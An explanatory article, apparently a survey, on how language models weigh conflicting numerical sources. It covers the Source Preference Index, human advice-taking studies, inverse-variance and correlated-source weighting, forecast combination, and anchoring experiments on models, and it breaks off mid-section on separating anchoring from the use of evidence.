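# How language models weigh conflicting numerical sources when they produce an estimate

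## The problem, and how a source's weight is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People increasingly use these models to read documents and report what they contain, but the documents often disagree. Suppose someone wants a single figure for the percentage of a city's households that own a car, and a search finds three documents that give 40, 46 and 70. Some of these documents may influence the model's answer more than others. Statisticians and psychologists who study advice have long asked how much each source counts and how much it should. Researchers have only recently begun to study this question in language models, and most of their work records which answer a model picks rather than how far a figure moves the model's answer.

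Disagreement of this kind is common. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Liu and others, which found that the evidence retrieved for 25% of open-domain questions is contradictory, even when the question is unambiguous.

### How the figures reach the model

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. The model calls one tool to search, which returns titles, addresses and short snippets, and another to fetch the raw text of a page. The results go into a pool of evidence, and the model writes its report from the question and that pool. Simpler systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which they run one search and paste the passages into the prompt, the text that a model reads before it answers. Either way, the 40, the 46 and the 70 become part of a long text. The software need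 not attach a weight to any of them, so an observer usually has to infer the weights by comparing prompts with answers.

Figures can also get lost before they reach the model producing the estimate, in which case they have no weight, however good their source. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted 73 numerical conflicts in the files for 11 due-diligence tasks, in which a model reviews a company's documents for warning signs. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. A model working alone found both conflicting figures in 50.2% of cases. When a lead model had to delegate the reading to other models, those models together found both figures in 68.7% of cases, but both reached the lead in only 24.4%.

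A model often has its own answer to the car question from training, and this prior acts like a fourth document. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested the prior's influence by altering the figures in retrieved pages. With no page to read, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation; the correct figure was 30 mg. When the page gave 30 or 45, the model repeated the page's figure. When the page gave 3 or 300, it went back to 20. Six models of that period generally adopted a figure less often the further it lay from the prior. Wu and colleagues classified each answer as matching the prior, the page or neither, so their study measures which source a model chose, and a compromise between the two figures would count as "neither".

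Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured the pull of the prior more finely, using probabilities. They recorded how probable a model found each candidate answer before any message arrived, and again after a message had proposed one of them. Their account has the form

final log-odds = w × initial log-odds + push from the message,

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities. A reader who follows Bayes' rule has w = 1, because new evidence adds to the earlier odds without erasing them. In nine open-weight models doing arithmetic, w lay between 0.20 and 0.65, so every one of them gave its own prior too little weight. The discount was steeper when the proposed answer came as a tool's output (w from 0.00 to 0.44) than when it came as a user's sentence (0.30 to 0.85). That matters here, since retrieved pages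 often arrive as tool output. Still, w multiplies log-odds and is not a share of the distance between two figures, so it cannot be set directly beside the weights defined below.

### Four ways to answer

A model can choose one figure and ignore the rest. Research agents seem prone to this when a document states an answer directly. *DRNOISE* (2026) kept the task, the truthful records and the search tool fixed, and added one plausible document that directly stated a conflicting answer. The agents did not consistently go back to the records and reconcile them.

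The model can average the numbers in its sources. The plain mean of 40, 46 and 70 is 52, and a weighted average can fall anywhere from 40 to 70. An answer of 52 is reasonable even though no document contains it. Most other kinds of answers, such as two candidate birthplaces, can't be averaged.

A model can give a range, such as "between 40 and 70". This shows that the sources disagree, but doesn't supply the single number the person asked for. An experiment that requires a single figure cannot show how often a model would have given a range instead.

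Or it can answer that the sources measure different things. Perhaps the 40 covers the city proper and the 70 includes the suburbs. Liu and colleagues use test questions of this type, among them one about the population of Cleveland, Wisconsin, for which the retrieved passages may give numbers from different dates. Averaging those would be a mistake under any weights, because each may be right for its own date. To respond this way a model must first notice the conflict, and the due-diligence experiment gives little reason to count on that. Models working alone flagged the planted conflict in 16.2% of cases, though they had come across both figures about three times as often. (Those conflicts came from deliberate edits, so the result concerns noticing a discrepancy and not explaining it.)

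### Weight and the Source Preference Index

Only choosing and averaging produce a single number, and weights are useful for describing those two. A source's weight is how much the estimate changes when that source's figure changes by one unit and everything else stays the same. If changing the third document's figure from 70 to 80 raised the model's answer from 55 to 59, that document's weight would be 4/10, or 0.4. Measuring a weight takes at least two runs with different figures, and in practice more, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

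Many experiments on models cannot measure a source's weight. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions and counted how often the answer matched one attributed to experts, friends or other models. The counts show which label has more influence, but not how much weight each gets, because a yes-or-no answer cannot move partway toward another answer.

For numerical answers, the older measure is the weight of advice, which psychologists use when a person makes an estimate, hears an adviser's figure and then revises:

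weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

It is 0 for someone who ignores the adviser and 1 for someone who adopts the advice outright. A model that reads three documents at once has usually stated no initial estimate, so the formula needs another starting point. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, use the mean of the other sources. They call the result the Source Preference Index, or SPI, and apply it in an experiment with four sources that a later section describes. The source under study is the focal source:

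SPI = (estimate − mean of others) / (focal figure − mean of others).

If the document with 70 is the focal source, the other documents average 43. If the model answers 55, then SPI = (55 − 43) / (70 − 43) = 12/27 = 0.44, so the answer is a little under halfway from that average to the focal value.

| Estimate | One way to arrive at it | SPI of the document with 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | copy the lowest figure | −0.11 |
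| 46 | copy the middle figure | 0.11 |
| 52 | average all three equally | 0.33 |
| 55 | take the midpoint of the lowest and highest | 0.44 |
| 70 | copy the highest figure | 1.00 |

Equal treatment gives an SPI of 0.33 with three sources and 0.25 with four. An SPI of 0.44 is therefore more than an equal share here, but for a person weighing one adviser against their own opinion, it would be less than the equal share of 0.5.

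Dividing by the gap lets Pradhan and Goley compare percentages, advertising returns and disease rates on one scale. Because the index keeps its sign, it works the same way whether the focal figure is above or below the others.

### What people do with advice

The weight of advice is a measure from judge-adviser studies, in which the "judge" is the person making the estimate. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, gave people a low, medium or high level of training on a judgement task, then stopped giving feedback and offered advice. Even well-trained judges took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help completely. Everyone took more advice from advisers with more experience than themselves. Experienced judges also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements, which Harvey and Fischer interpret as a way of sharing responsibility.

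Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, reports that people in that experiment typically moved 20 to 30% of the way to the adviser's estimate, and found much the same with a different task. Thirty students guessed the dates of 15 historical events, saw another student's guess for each, and guessed again, with a bonus for accuracy. In the sample question, about the opening of the Suez Canal, the first guess is 1905 and the adviser's is 1830. Someone who settled on 1885 would have moved 20 years out of 75, a weight of 0.27, which is also the average Yaniv observed. People who knew more gave advice less weight (0.20 against 0.33), and in a second experiment the better-informed group also discounted distant advice more than near advice. Means of 0.2 to 0.3 are common in this literature, according to Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), though results pooled over many experiments are closer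 to 0.4.

An average weight of 0.27 can combine many small revisions with some large ones. In Yaniv's study, 58% of the individual weights were low (0 to 0.3), 20% were medium and 22% were high (0.7 or more). Soll and Larrick (2009) describe two main strategies, choosing one of the estimates and averaging them, and Himmelstein and Budescu model each revision as a decision to decline, adopt or compromise. A model's mean estimate can likewise be a number it never gave as an answer. If it answers 46 on six runs and 70 on four, its mean estimate is 55.6.

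These findings may carry over only partly to a model reading documents, because the human discount is mostly a preference for one's own opinion, and a model with three retrieved pages is closer to someone combining other people's estimates. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* found that participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining the estimates of others. However, *Combining advice* (Harries, Yaniv and Harvey) found that people discount an extreme opinion in a small set, and the 70 is in roughly that position beside the 40 and the 46.

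Harvey and colleagues (2000), in *Using advice and assessing its quality*, found that people who received advice from four sources were better at assessing the advice than at using it. Combinations built from their own quality ratings were better than their actual judgements. A GPT-4 agent showed a fairly close parallel in *Human aversion?* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025), where it merged two predictions and rated its trust in each predictor. When both predictors had similarly large errors, the label "human" lowered a prediction's weight by about 1.5 points out of 100 compared with an unidentified source, with no detectable change in stated trust. The effect is small, but it is a reason to work out weights from the estimates instead of asking the model for them.

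### Why the index does not show whether a weight is right

SPI equals a source's weight only when the estimate is a weighted average of the documents alone and the other documents share the remaining weight equally. The answer of 55, for example, gives an SPI of 0.44, but the model could have reached it in different ways. It could have given the 70 a weight of 0.44 and each of the others 0.28. It could have ignored the 46 and averaged 40 and 70. Or it could have ignored the 70 and averaged the other documents' mean of 43 with a prior of 67. Changing the 70 to 80 would distinguish these cases, since the answers would then be about 59, 60 and 55, respectively.

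The SPI can also take extreme values when the gap is small. If the focal figure were 45 and the others averaged 43, an estimate of 47 would have an SPI of 2. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) handles the same problem in the weight of advice in two ways. The first drops every case with a gap under five units and clips the remaining ratios to the range 0 to 1. The second fits a single weight to all cases at once, which makes each case count in proportion to the square of its gap. The two methods can give different results if advice has less influence the further it is from the initial estimate, as it did among Yaniv's better-informed students.

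Feng and colleagues calculate a source's weight differently, dividing the answer's distance from the other source by the sum of its distances from both. With sources at 40 and 70, answers of 64 and 80 both give the 70 a weight of 0.8, although 80 is higher than both sources. SPI would give 0.8 for 64 and 1.33 for 80.

Pradhan and Goley warn that the index becomes more sensitive to stray changes in the answer as more sources agree with the focal one, because the mean of the others moves towards the focal value and the gap shrinks. If the document with 46 had also given 70, the gap would fall from 27 to 15, and a stray change of one unit in the answer would shift the index almost twice as far. They therefore draw their main conclusions from comparisons in which the same number of sources agree.

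None of these repairs accounts for how large each source's error is likely to be, because the formula still uses only the figures and the estimate. If the 70 comes from a full census of households and the 40 and 46 come from two small online polls, an SPI of 0.44 is probably too low. If the 40 comes from the census and the 70 from a poll, the same SPI is probably too high.

Yaniv knew the true dates, so he could calculate the best weights for the students to have put on advice. These averaged 0.44 (the same as in the example above, by coincidence), while the students used 0.27. Even so, the advice cut their average error from 56.2 years to 44.8, and adding 0.17 to every weight would have improved their final estimates by only another 3 to 6%, a gain too small to be statistically significant. The students and their advisers were about equally accurate. When one source is much worse than the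 rest, there is less reason to expect a wrong weight to make so little difference to accuracy.

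## What weighting would be correct

The right weight for a source depends on how large its error is likely to be compared with the other sources' errors. Suppose the three documents on car ownership also report standard errors of 2 percentage points for the 40 percent figure, 4 for the 46 and 10 for the 70. A standard error is the typical size of the error in a reported figure. If errors follow a bell curve, the true value lies within one standard error of the figure about two times in three.

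The simplest case assumes that each figure is unbiased, meaning that if its source repeated the survey many times, the errors would average out to zero. It also assumes that the errors are independent, so knowing one document's error would not help predict another's.

### Independent, unbiased figures

Mandap (2026), in *Statistical Foundations for a Google Play User-Review Sentiment Index*, derives the best weights for two such sources. The paper is about combining star ratings with the text of reviews, but the derivation works for any two figures. Give the first source a weight of w and the second 1 − w. Any such average of unbiased figures is itself unbiased, so what remains is to make its variance (the square of its standard error) as small as possible. With standard errors s₁ and s₂, the variance is

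w²s₁² + (1 − w)²s₂².

It is smallest where its slope, 2ws₁² − 2(1 − w)s₂², equals zero. Solving for w gives

w = (1/s₁²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²).

Each source's weight should be proportional to the reciprocal of its squared standard error, a rule called inverse-variance weighting. A source with half the standard error of another should get four times the weight. The same rule applies to three or more sources, and the standard error of the combined estimate is one divided by the square root of the sum of these reciprocals.

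| Figure | Standard error | 1 / standard error² | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 0.2500 | 0.775 |
| 46 | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.194 |
| 70 | 10 | 0.0100 | 0.031 |

The weighted mean is 42.1, with a standard error of 1.8. The median is 46. The plain mean is 52, and under these assumptions its standard error is 3.7, so averaging the three documents equally would usually give a worse estimate than using only the first document's figure of 40.

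The correct weight for the 70 is about 0.03. But its Source Preference Index at the correct answer is slightly negative, (42.1 − 43) / (70 − 43) = −0.03, because the index gives equal weight to the 40 and the 46, when the 40 should count four times as much as the 46. A small negative index here therefore does not show that a model pushed its answer away from the 70.

Small departures from the best weights add little to the standard error. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would move the estimate to 44.8, but its standard error would be only 2.0.

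Mandap shows that, for bell-curve errors, a prior enters the formula as one more source. If a model's prior estimate were 50, with a standard error of 5, the prior should get a weight of 0.11, and the combined estimate would rise to 43.0. By Mandap's formula, this prior reduces the expected squared error only if the true value is within 7.3 points of 50. The prior must also be independent of the documents, because a model trained on one of the same surveys would count that survey twice.

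### Figures that disagree more than their errors allow

The standard error would still be 1.8 if the third document had given 43 instead of 70, because the formula uses only the stated errors. A combined result can therefore look inconsistent with the figures it combines, as D'Agostini points out in *On a curious bias arising when the √(χ²/ν) scaling prescription is first applied to a sub-sample of the individual results*.

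A chi-squared statistic checks for this by dividing each figure's distance from the weighted mean by the figure's standard error, squaring the results and adding them up. The three documents contribute 1.10, 0.95 and 7.79, a total of 9.8. If the assumptions held, the total would average 2, the number of figures minus one (its "degrees of freedom"), and it would reach 9.8 less than 1% of the time. So at least one source probably understates its error or is biased. Most of the total comes from the 70, but that doesn't show which source is at fault, because the 40 and the 46 might share a mistake.

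Physicists who compile measurements meet this problem often, and one remedy is the Particle Data Group's scale factor. It multiplies every standard error by

S = √(chi-squared / degrees of freedom),

which is √(9.8/2) = 2.2 here. The estimate stays at 42.1, since multiplying all the errors by one number leaves the weights alone, but its standard error grows from 1.8 to 3.9. The reasoning is that nobody knows which errors are too small, so the compilers treat all of them as too small to the same degree. (Their full rule leaves very imprecise figures out of the calculation of S. The 70 is just imprecise enough to drop out, and the 40 and the 46 on their own give an S of 1.3.)

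The bias named in D'Agostini's title arises when someone applies the factor to part of the data before combining it with the rest. Suppose an earlier review had merged the 46 and the 70 into 49.3 and scaled up its standard error to 8.3. A reader who combined that result with the 40 would get 40.5, whereas combining the same three surveys all at once gives 42.1.

Random-effects meta-analysis, a common method for pooling medical trials, handles the extra disagreement differently. Meta-analysts assume that each study has its own true value, because studies differ in place, method and participants, and that these values scatter around a common centre with variance τ². Each study's weight is then proportional to 1 / (standard error² + τ²). For the three documents, the usual estimate of τ² is 67, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 8.2 points. The weights become 0.438, 0.375 and 0.187,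 and the estimate rises to 47.9 with a standard error of 5.6.

This raises the weight of the 70 sixfold because the 70 disagrees with the other figures. If that document had given 43, the estimate of τ² would have been zero and the document's weight would have stayed at 0.03. The increase is reasonable if the surveys measured somewhat different things, but not if the 70 is a misprint. Three figures are also far too few to estimate τ² well. Defensible answers therefore range from about 42 to about 48, depending on why the documents disagree, and a standard error of 1.8 is too small for any of them.

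### Sources that share errors

Two newspapers may quote the same survey, and two surveys may both miss people who don't answer the telephone. In 1969 Bates and Granger worked out the best weights for two sources with related errors, in a paper that prompted much of the later research on combining forecasts. If ρ is the correlation between the errors, the first source's weight is

w₁ = (s₂² − ρs₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂),

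and the second source gets the rest. With ρ = 0 this is inverse-variance weighting again.

Their example was a year of forecasts of passenger miles flown. Liu and Vasnev (2026) reprint the monthly errors in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*. The two methods had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and the plain average of their forecasts had 150. In July the errors were −24 and +10, and averaging left an error of −7. In March they were +18 and +24, and averaging helped little because both methods missed in the same direction.

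Correlation can even make the best weight negative. If the 40 and the 46 have standard errors of 2 and 4, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives weights of 11.2/10.4 = 1.08 for the 40 and −0.08 for the 46. The estimate is then 39.5, lower than both figures. This happens because when the first document is 1 point too high, the second is on average 1.2 points too high, so if the second figure is above the first, the more likely explanation is that both are too high. The weaker source gets a negative weight whenever the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard error to the larger, which is 0.5 here.

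A negative weight is probably not worth using in practice. It reduces the standard error only from 2 to 1.98, and it depends on a correlation that a reader will rarely know. The estimate would be 40.4 at a correlation of 0.4 and 36.6 at 0.9. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* reports that the combined result is also quite sensitive to dependence in a more general model. Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, note that some decision makers might consider an estimate outside the range of the forecasts unreasonable, and they test a version that moves it back to the nearest forecast. If a reader knows only that two documents probably have a common origin, it seems sensible to set the weaker one's weight no lower than zero.

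Shared errors also limit how much a large number of sources can add. If n sources have equal standard errors and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent sources. Ten sources with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 10/8.2, or about 1.2 independent ones. A hundred would be worth just under 1.25, and no number of them could be worth more. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, treat the general case, in which a set of dependent sources is likewise equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

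Exact copies are the extreme case. Suppose nine pages repeat one survey's figure of 46, and a tenth reports an independent survey of equal quality that found 40. The correct estimate is 43, the average of the two surveys, whereas averaging all ten pages gives 45.4.

A reader can sometimes trace a common origin from a citation or an identical odd decimal. *Combining Overlapping Information* deals with experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information. Sources that agree more closely than their stated errors predict may also share an origin. Under the equal-correlation assumption, chi-squared averages (n − 1)(1 − ρ), so for ten sources with a correlation of 0.8 it would average 1.8, instead of 9 if they were independent. *Averaging Correlated Data* (Schmelling, 1994) proposes a way to estimate the effective size of the correlations from the data when their exact pattern is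 unknown. However, understated errors raise chi-squared and shared errors lower it, so both may be present even when its value looks normal.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Forecasters can estimate these weights from records of past errors, but they have often found that a plain average does better. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004.

In a 1986 study, for example, Clemen and Winkler combined forecasts of growth in US gross national product from four major econometric models, using the 20 previous observations to estimate the variances and correlations. For nominal growth one quarter ahead, the mean squared error was 18.2 with the plain average and 25.3 with the full formula. When they ignored the correlations and weighted each model only by its own record, the error was 18.4. The full formula did worse than the plain average in seven of eight comparisons,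 which covered nominal and real growth at four horizons.

Estimation error is the usual explanation. Four sources have four variances and six correlations, and 20 observations are too few to estimate these ten numbers well. When the errors are highly correlated, as they often are among economic forecasts, a small change in an estimated correlation can change the weights a lot. Weights are even harder to estimate from surveys of experts because samples are small and some forecasts are missing, as Ren and Wang (2025) point out in *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?*

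Unequal weights may also improve little on equal ones. In the passenger-miles example, the two methods' errors have a correlation of 0.56, and the Bates and Granger formula gives weights of 0.47 and 0.53. Even with the whole year's errors known in advance, those weights would have reduced the mean squared error only from 150.0 to 149.9. Errors in estimating the weights could easily outweigh that gain. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, derives bounds on the possible gain and observes that estimation error can explain why equal weights do better only if the gain is small enough.

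Some researchers don't accept that account. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to the way forecasters usually produce and compare combinations. Statistical tests can lack the power to detect a weighted combination's real advantage over the plain average, and more efficient estimation, where feasible, avoids the problem. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, suspect that selection plays a part. Researchers often start with forecasts that have already been screened, so the candidates are about equally good and equal weights are nearly optimal. Researchers may also say less about the plain average when it does badly. In simulations by Qian and colleagues, adding a poor or redundant forecast could substantially change the plain average's performance.

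The objection about screening matters for a model that reads search results, where a census may appear beside a poll of 50 people. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) gives an idea of the risk. Equal weights lowered the average error in most of its test cases but led to a loss of 9.7% in the worst case. Weights inversely proportional to recent error reduced the worst-case loss to 2.8%. These weights were nearly equal in almost every case and differed more only where one forecaster was clearly better.

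Equal weights are therefore a good default for someone who cannot tell the sources apart. Clemen and Winkler describe a plain average as treating the forecasters as exchangeable. Their Bayesian method starts from that belief and departs from it as evidence accumulates, and it did about as well as the plain average. But when the sources report standard errors of 2, 4 and 10, a reader already has a reason to weight them differently, and would need a reason to distrust those standard errors before going back to the plain average of 52.

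### Outliers and overconfident sources

A median protects against a gross error in one source. If someone had mistyped the 70 as 700, the plain mean would rise from 52 to 262. The inverse-variance mean would rise from 42.1 to 61.6, even though that document has a small weight, while the median would stay at 46.

This protection can make the estimate less precise. For three equally accurate sources with bell-curve errors, the median's standard error is 16% larger than the mean's, and for a large number of sources it is 25% larger. The median also doesn't use the stated standard errors, and it fails if most of the sources share a mistake. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, finds little consensus on whether the mean or the median forecasts better. It reports some support for trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme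 figures, when the forecasts vary widely. A median seems safest when a reader has several sources of similar quality, cannot check them, and fears that one or two are badly wrong.

More often, the standard error is too small. A survey's published error usually covers only random sampling variation, not the bias from a leading question or an unrepresentative sample. Hammitt and Shlyakhter, writing on the value of information, describe overconfidence as well documented and count the neglect of possible surprises as part of it.

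A reader can use a source's track record to correct for understated errors. Suppose a source's 95% intervals have contained the truth only half the time. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the figure and a 50% interval 0.67, so the source's real standard errors are about 2.9 times the stated ones. If the document that gives 40 had that record, its standard error would be 5.8 instead of 2, its weight would fall from 0.78 to 0.29, and the estimate would rise from 42.1 to 46.6. But if all three sources were overconfident by the same factor, the estimate would stay at 42.1 and only its standard error would grow. To choose the weights, a reader therefore needs to know which sources understate their errors more than others.

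Without a track record for the sources, a reader can add the same allowance for unreported error to every variance. An allowance with a standard error of 3 points raises the standard errors of 2, 4 and 10 to 3.6, 5 and 10.4, and the estimate becomes 44.1. The size of the allowance is a judgement, but even a modest one prevents a source from getting nearly all the weight because it reports a very small error.

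### Raw or logarithmic averages

The plain mean of 10 and 1,000 is 505. Averaging their logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean, 100, which is ten times the lower figure and a tenth of the higher one. Averaging the raw figures is better when errors are of similar absolute size, as with repeated thermometer readings, while averaging logarithms is better for positive quantities that sources tend to get wrong by a factor, such as the cost of a large project or the number of deaths in a war. Bordley (1982) shows that one general Bayesian approach leads to the Bates and Granger results in some cases and to geometric averaging in others. The choice hardly matters for the car figures, since their geometric mean is 50.5 and their plain mean is 52.

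Inverse-variance weighting can go badly wrong on the raw scale if errors are proportional to the figures. Suppose that both sources give standard errors of half their figure, so 5 for the 10 and 500 for the 1,000. The first then seems a hundred times more precise, gets a weight of 0.9999 and pulls the estimate to 10.1. The delta method, which Mandap also derives, gives the approximate standard error of a figure's natural logarithm as its standard error divided by the figure. That is 0.5 for both sources. They deserve equal weights, and the estimate is 100. (The approximation is rough for errors as large as these.)

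An estimate of 100 is closer to a median than to an expected value. An insurer who wanted the average loss over many such cases would need a higher number, because the few very large losses raise the average.

On the log scale the two figures are also 6.5 standard errors apart. Random error is a poor explanation for a gap that large, so a reader should suspect that one source is wrong or that the two measure different things.

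### When no average is right

Weighting cannot fix an average of figures that measure different things, such as one for the city proper and one that includes the suburbs. Definitions can also differ, since one survey may count company cars and another leave them out. Mandap recommends stating the target quantity before choosing an estimation method. For the car question, that means settling the place, date and definition before deciding which figures are relevant.

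A reader can sometimes adjust a figure instead of discarding it. Suppose the survey behind the 46 is nine years old, and ownership drifts unpredictably by about 1 point a year. Each year adds 1 to the variance, which grows from 16 to 25. The standard error is then 5, and the figure's weight falls from 0.19 to 0.13. If ownership had followed a known trend, the reader would also shift the figure to account for it. If nobody can estimate the adjustment, it is better to report the figure that fits the question and mention what the other one measures.

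Averaging can also be wrong when the figures refer to the same thing. Suppose one page gives a company's headcount as 1,200 and another as 12,000, and one of them has a misplaced zero. The average, 6,600, is almost certainly false. It may still minimise the expected squared error, but a person who wants the actual headcount would do better with the more probable figure and a warning about the other.

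### Properties of a correct weighting

- The estimate does not depend on the order of the sources, and numbers that carry no information about the quantity have no weight.
- Among independent, unbiased sources, weights are proportional to one divided by the squared standard error. Halving a source's standard error quadruples its weight relative to each of the others.
- Stated reliability affects a source's weight only as far as it predicts actual accuracy. Multiplying every standard error by the same number leaves the estimate unchanged.
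- If a reader has no information about which sources are more accurate or which of them share errors, their weights are equal.
- If errors are independent, all weights are positive and add up to 1, counting the prior as a source. The estimate then lies between the lowest and the highest figure.
- An exact copy of a figure adds nothing, and sources that share part of their error count for less than the same number of independent ones.
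- Disagreement beyond the stated errors makes the result more uncertain, and calls for a check on whether the sources measure the same thing.
- A figure for a different date, definition or population has no weight until someone has adjusted it to fit the question.

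## An arbitrary number in the prompt, high or low

People often give weight to a number that carries no information about the quantity they are estimating, though it should have none. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman had people watch a wheel stop at a number, say whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was larger or smaller than that number, and then estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. Psychologists call the number from the wheel an anchor and its effect on the estimate anchoring.

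Jacowitz and Kahneman later used this measure of its strength:

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

For the United Nations question, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36. It is a weight in the same sense as before, so it is 0 if the anchor has no effect and 1 if people repeat it. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual range for people as 0.4 to 0.6.

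Anchoring is easier to measure in models than in people. A person who has seen an arbitrary number can't forget it, so psychologists show a high number to one group and a low number to another, then compare their estimates. A researcher can give the same model both versions of a question in separate conversations, as often as necessary.

### How far anchors move a model's estimates

Huang and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on 60 questions whose answers the models were unlikely to know. A model first said whether, for example, Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then estimated the number. Most models answered each question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one. The average anchoring index ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.62 for Llama-3.2-1B, with GPT-4o at 0.34 and GPT-4o-mini at 0.48. The better models therefore anchored somewhat less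 than people usually do. These figures may be a little too high, because Huang and colleagues took the absolute value of the index for each question. Movement away from the anchor counted the same as movement towards it, so random variation could only raise the average.

Another 40 questions each followed a plainly irrelevant sentence. For instance, the model read that a slot machine had stopped on 114 and then had to estimate a pelican's weight in kilograms. These sentences affected the stronger models less. GPT-4o's answers changed significantly, and by more than 20% on average, for 13% of the questions, compared with 68% for Llama-3.2-1B. The test counts changes in either direction, so it shows that the sentence affected the answer but not whether the answer moved towards the irrelevant number.

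The two models that write a reasoning trace before they answer, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, had the lowest index and the smallest overall share of affected questions. They are also much larger than most of the others, so the comparison can't show whether reasoning made the difference. Huang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of reasoning by changing the instructions for two small models. Telling the models to first set out a standard for a good answer and then apply it lowered the index from 0.39 to 0.31 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.46 to 0.34 in Qwen2.5-7B. But the same instructions raised the share of questions that an irrelevant sentence affected, from 29% to 33% in Llama and from 35% to 50% in Qwen. Simply asking the models to think carefully changed the index little, and extra background knowledge about the question raised Llama's overall share of affected questions from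 35% to 51%.

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, found that reasoning models again anchored less in simulated price negotiations. Jhang (2026), reviewing earlier work in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, cites that result along with contrary evidence that the stronger GPT models of the time stayed anchored when told to reason step by step or to ignore the anchor. Reasoning probably weakens anchoring in many cases, but it doesn't reliably eliminate it.

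*Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* reports that, in a pricing scenario, the anchoring index was 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4.5, while the other models tested gave the same answers whatever the anchor.

A model's answer can stay the same while the probabilities behind it change. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) measured those probabilities in six small, older models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. The prompts copied the wheel experiment but asked about other groups of countries, since the models might have memorised the original. For each prompt, Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability the model assigned to every answer from 0% to 100%, and took the probability-weighted average as the model's estimate. Replacing 10 with 65 raised this estimate by a median of 7.17 points across the six models (an index of 0.13). People's estimates in the 1974 experiment rose by 20 points,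 but on a single question. Individual models' estimates rose by much more than 7 points on some questions and fell on others.

### What the model already knows

These averages combine questions on which a model has a firm answer with questions on which it has almost none. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, separated the two for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, by comparing general-knowledge questions with questions of the same structure about invented commodities, which the model could not have learned about. The median index was 0.000 on general knowledge and between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented quantities, where the model more or less repeated the anchor. The comparable figure for people is about 0.49.

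Bose also tried telling the model that it was taking part in a study of anchoring. This did not reduce the effect, and the index for invented quantities rose slightly, from 0.95 to 1.01. Adding a sentence that described the model as sceptical and independent-minded lowered the index only to 0.90. In 3 to 4% of the answers about invented quantities, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger, so Bose reports medians.

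A model's confidence may matter more than its knowledge in resisting an anchor. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, summarise an earlier study by Owusu and Feldman, which found that models could resist an anchor when they were confident of a wrong answer. Models with low confidence remained susceptible even when their answers were accurate. The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant also changed the effect. If the finding about confidence holds for retrieved documents, a model would weight its prior by its confidence rather than its accuracy, and confident mistakes would be the hardest for any source to correct.

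### Bias or use of evidence

Repeating the only number in the prompt is not obviously a mistake. Suppose a model's prior for the percentage of households with a car is 50, with a standard error of 30, and it reads a number that it takes for a rough estimate with a standard error of 10. Inverse-variance weighting gives the number a weight of

(1/10²) / (1/10² + 1/30²) = 0.90.

If the prior's standard error were 1, the correct weight for the same number would be 0.01. Both of Bose's results could therefore come from one correct rule, and Bose accepts that following the anchor may have been rational. The human value of 0.49 is also about what the rule gives when the prior and the number are equally precise. Testing the model on questions about which it has partial knowledge would help to show whether it follows such a rule, but Bose has not yet done this.

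If the number comes from spinning a wheel, its standard error is effectively infinite, so it should get zero weight however uncertain the model's own estimate is. The fjord question falls between a random number and a stated estimate. The prompt didn't describe 2,500 as an estimate, but people who ask whether something is more or less than 2,500 usually have a reason for choosing that number.

To separate anchoring from the use of evidence, an experiment has to keep the number and change what the prompt says about its origin. Jhang did this with 50 factual questions. The anchors were 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5. In one version of the prompt they came from an unrelated random-number generator, and in the other from a reliable reference source. Subtracting the index for the random version from the index for the reliable version leaves the part of the influence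 that depends on the source. (Jhang calculates both indices from logarithms, for reasons that matter below.)

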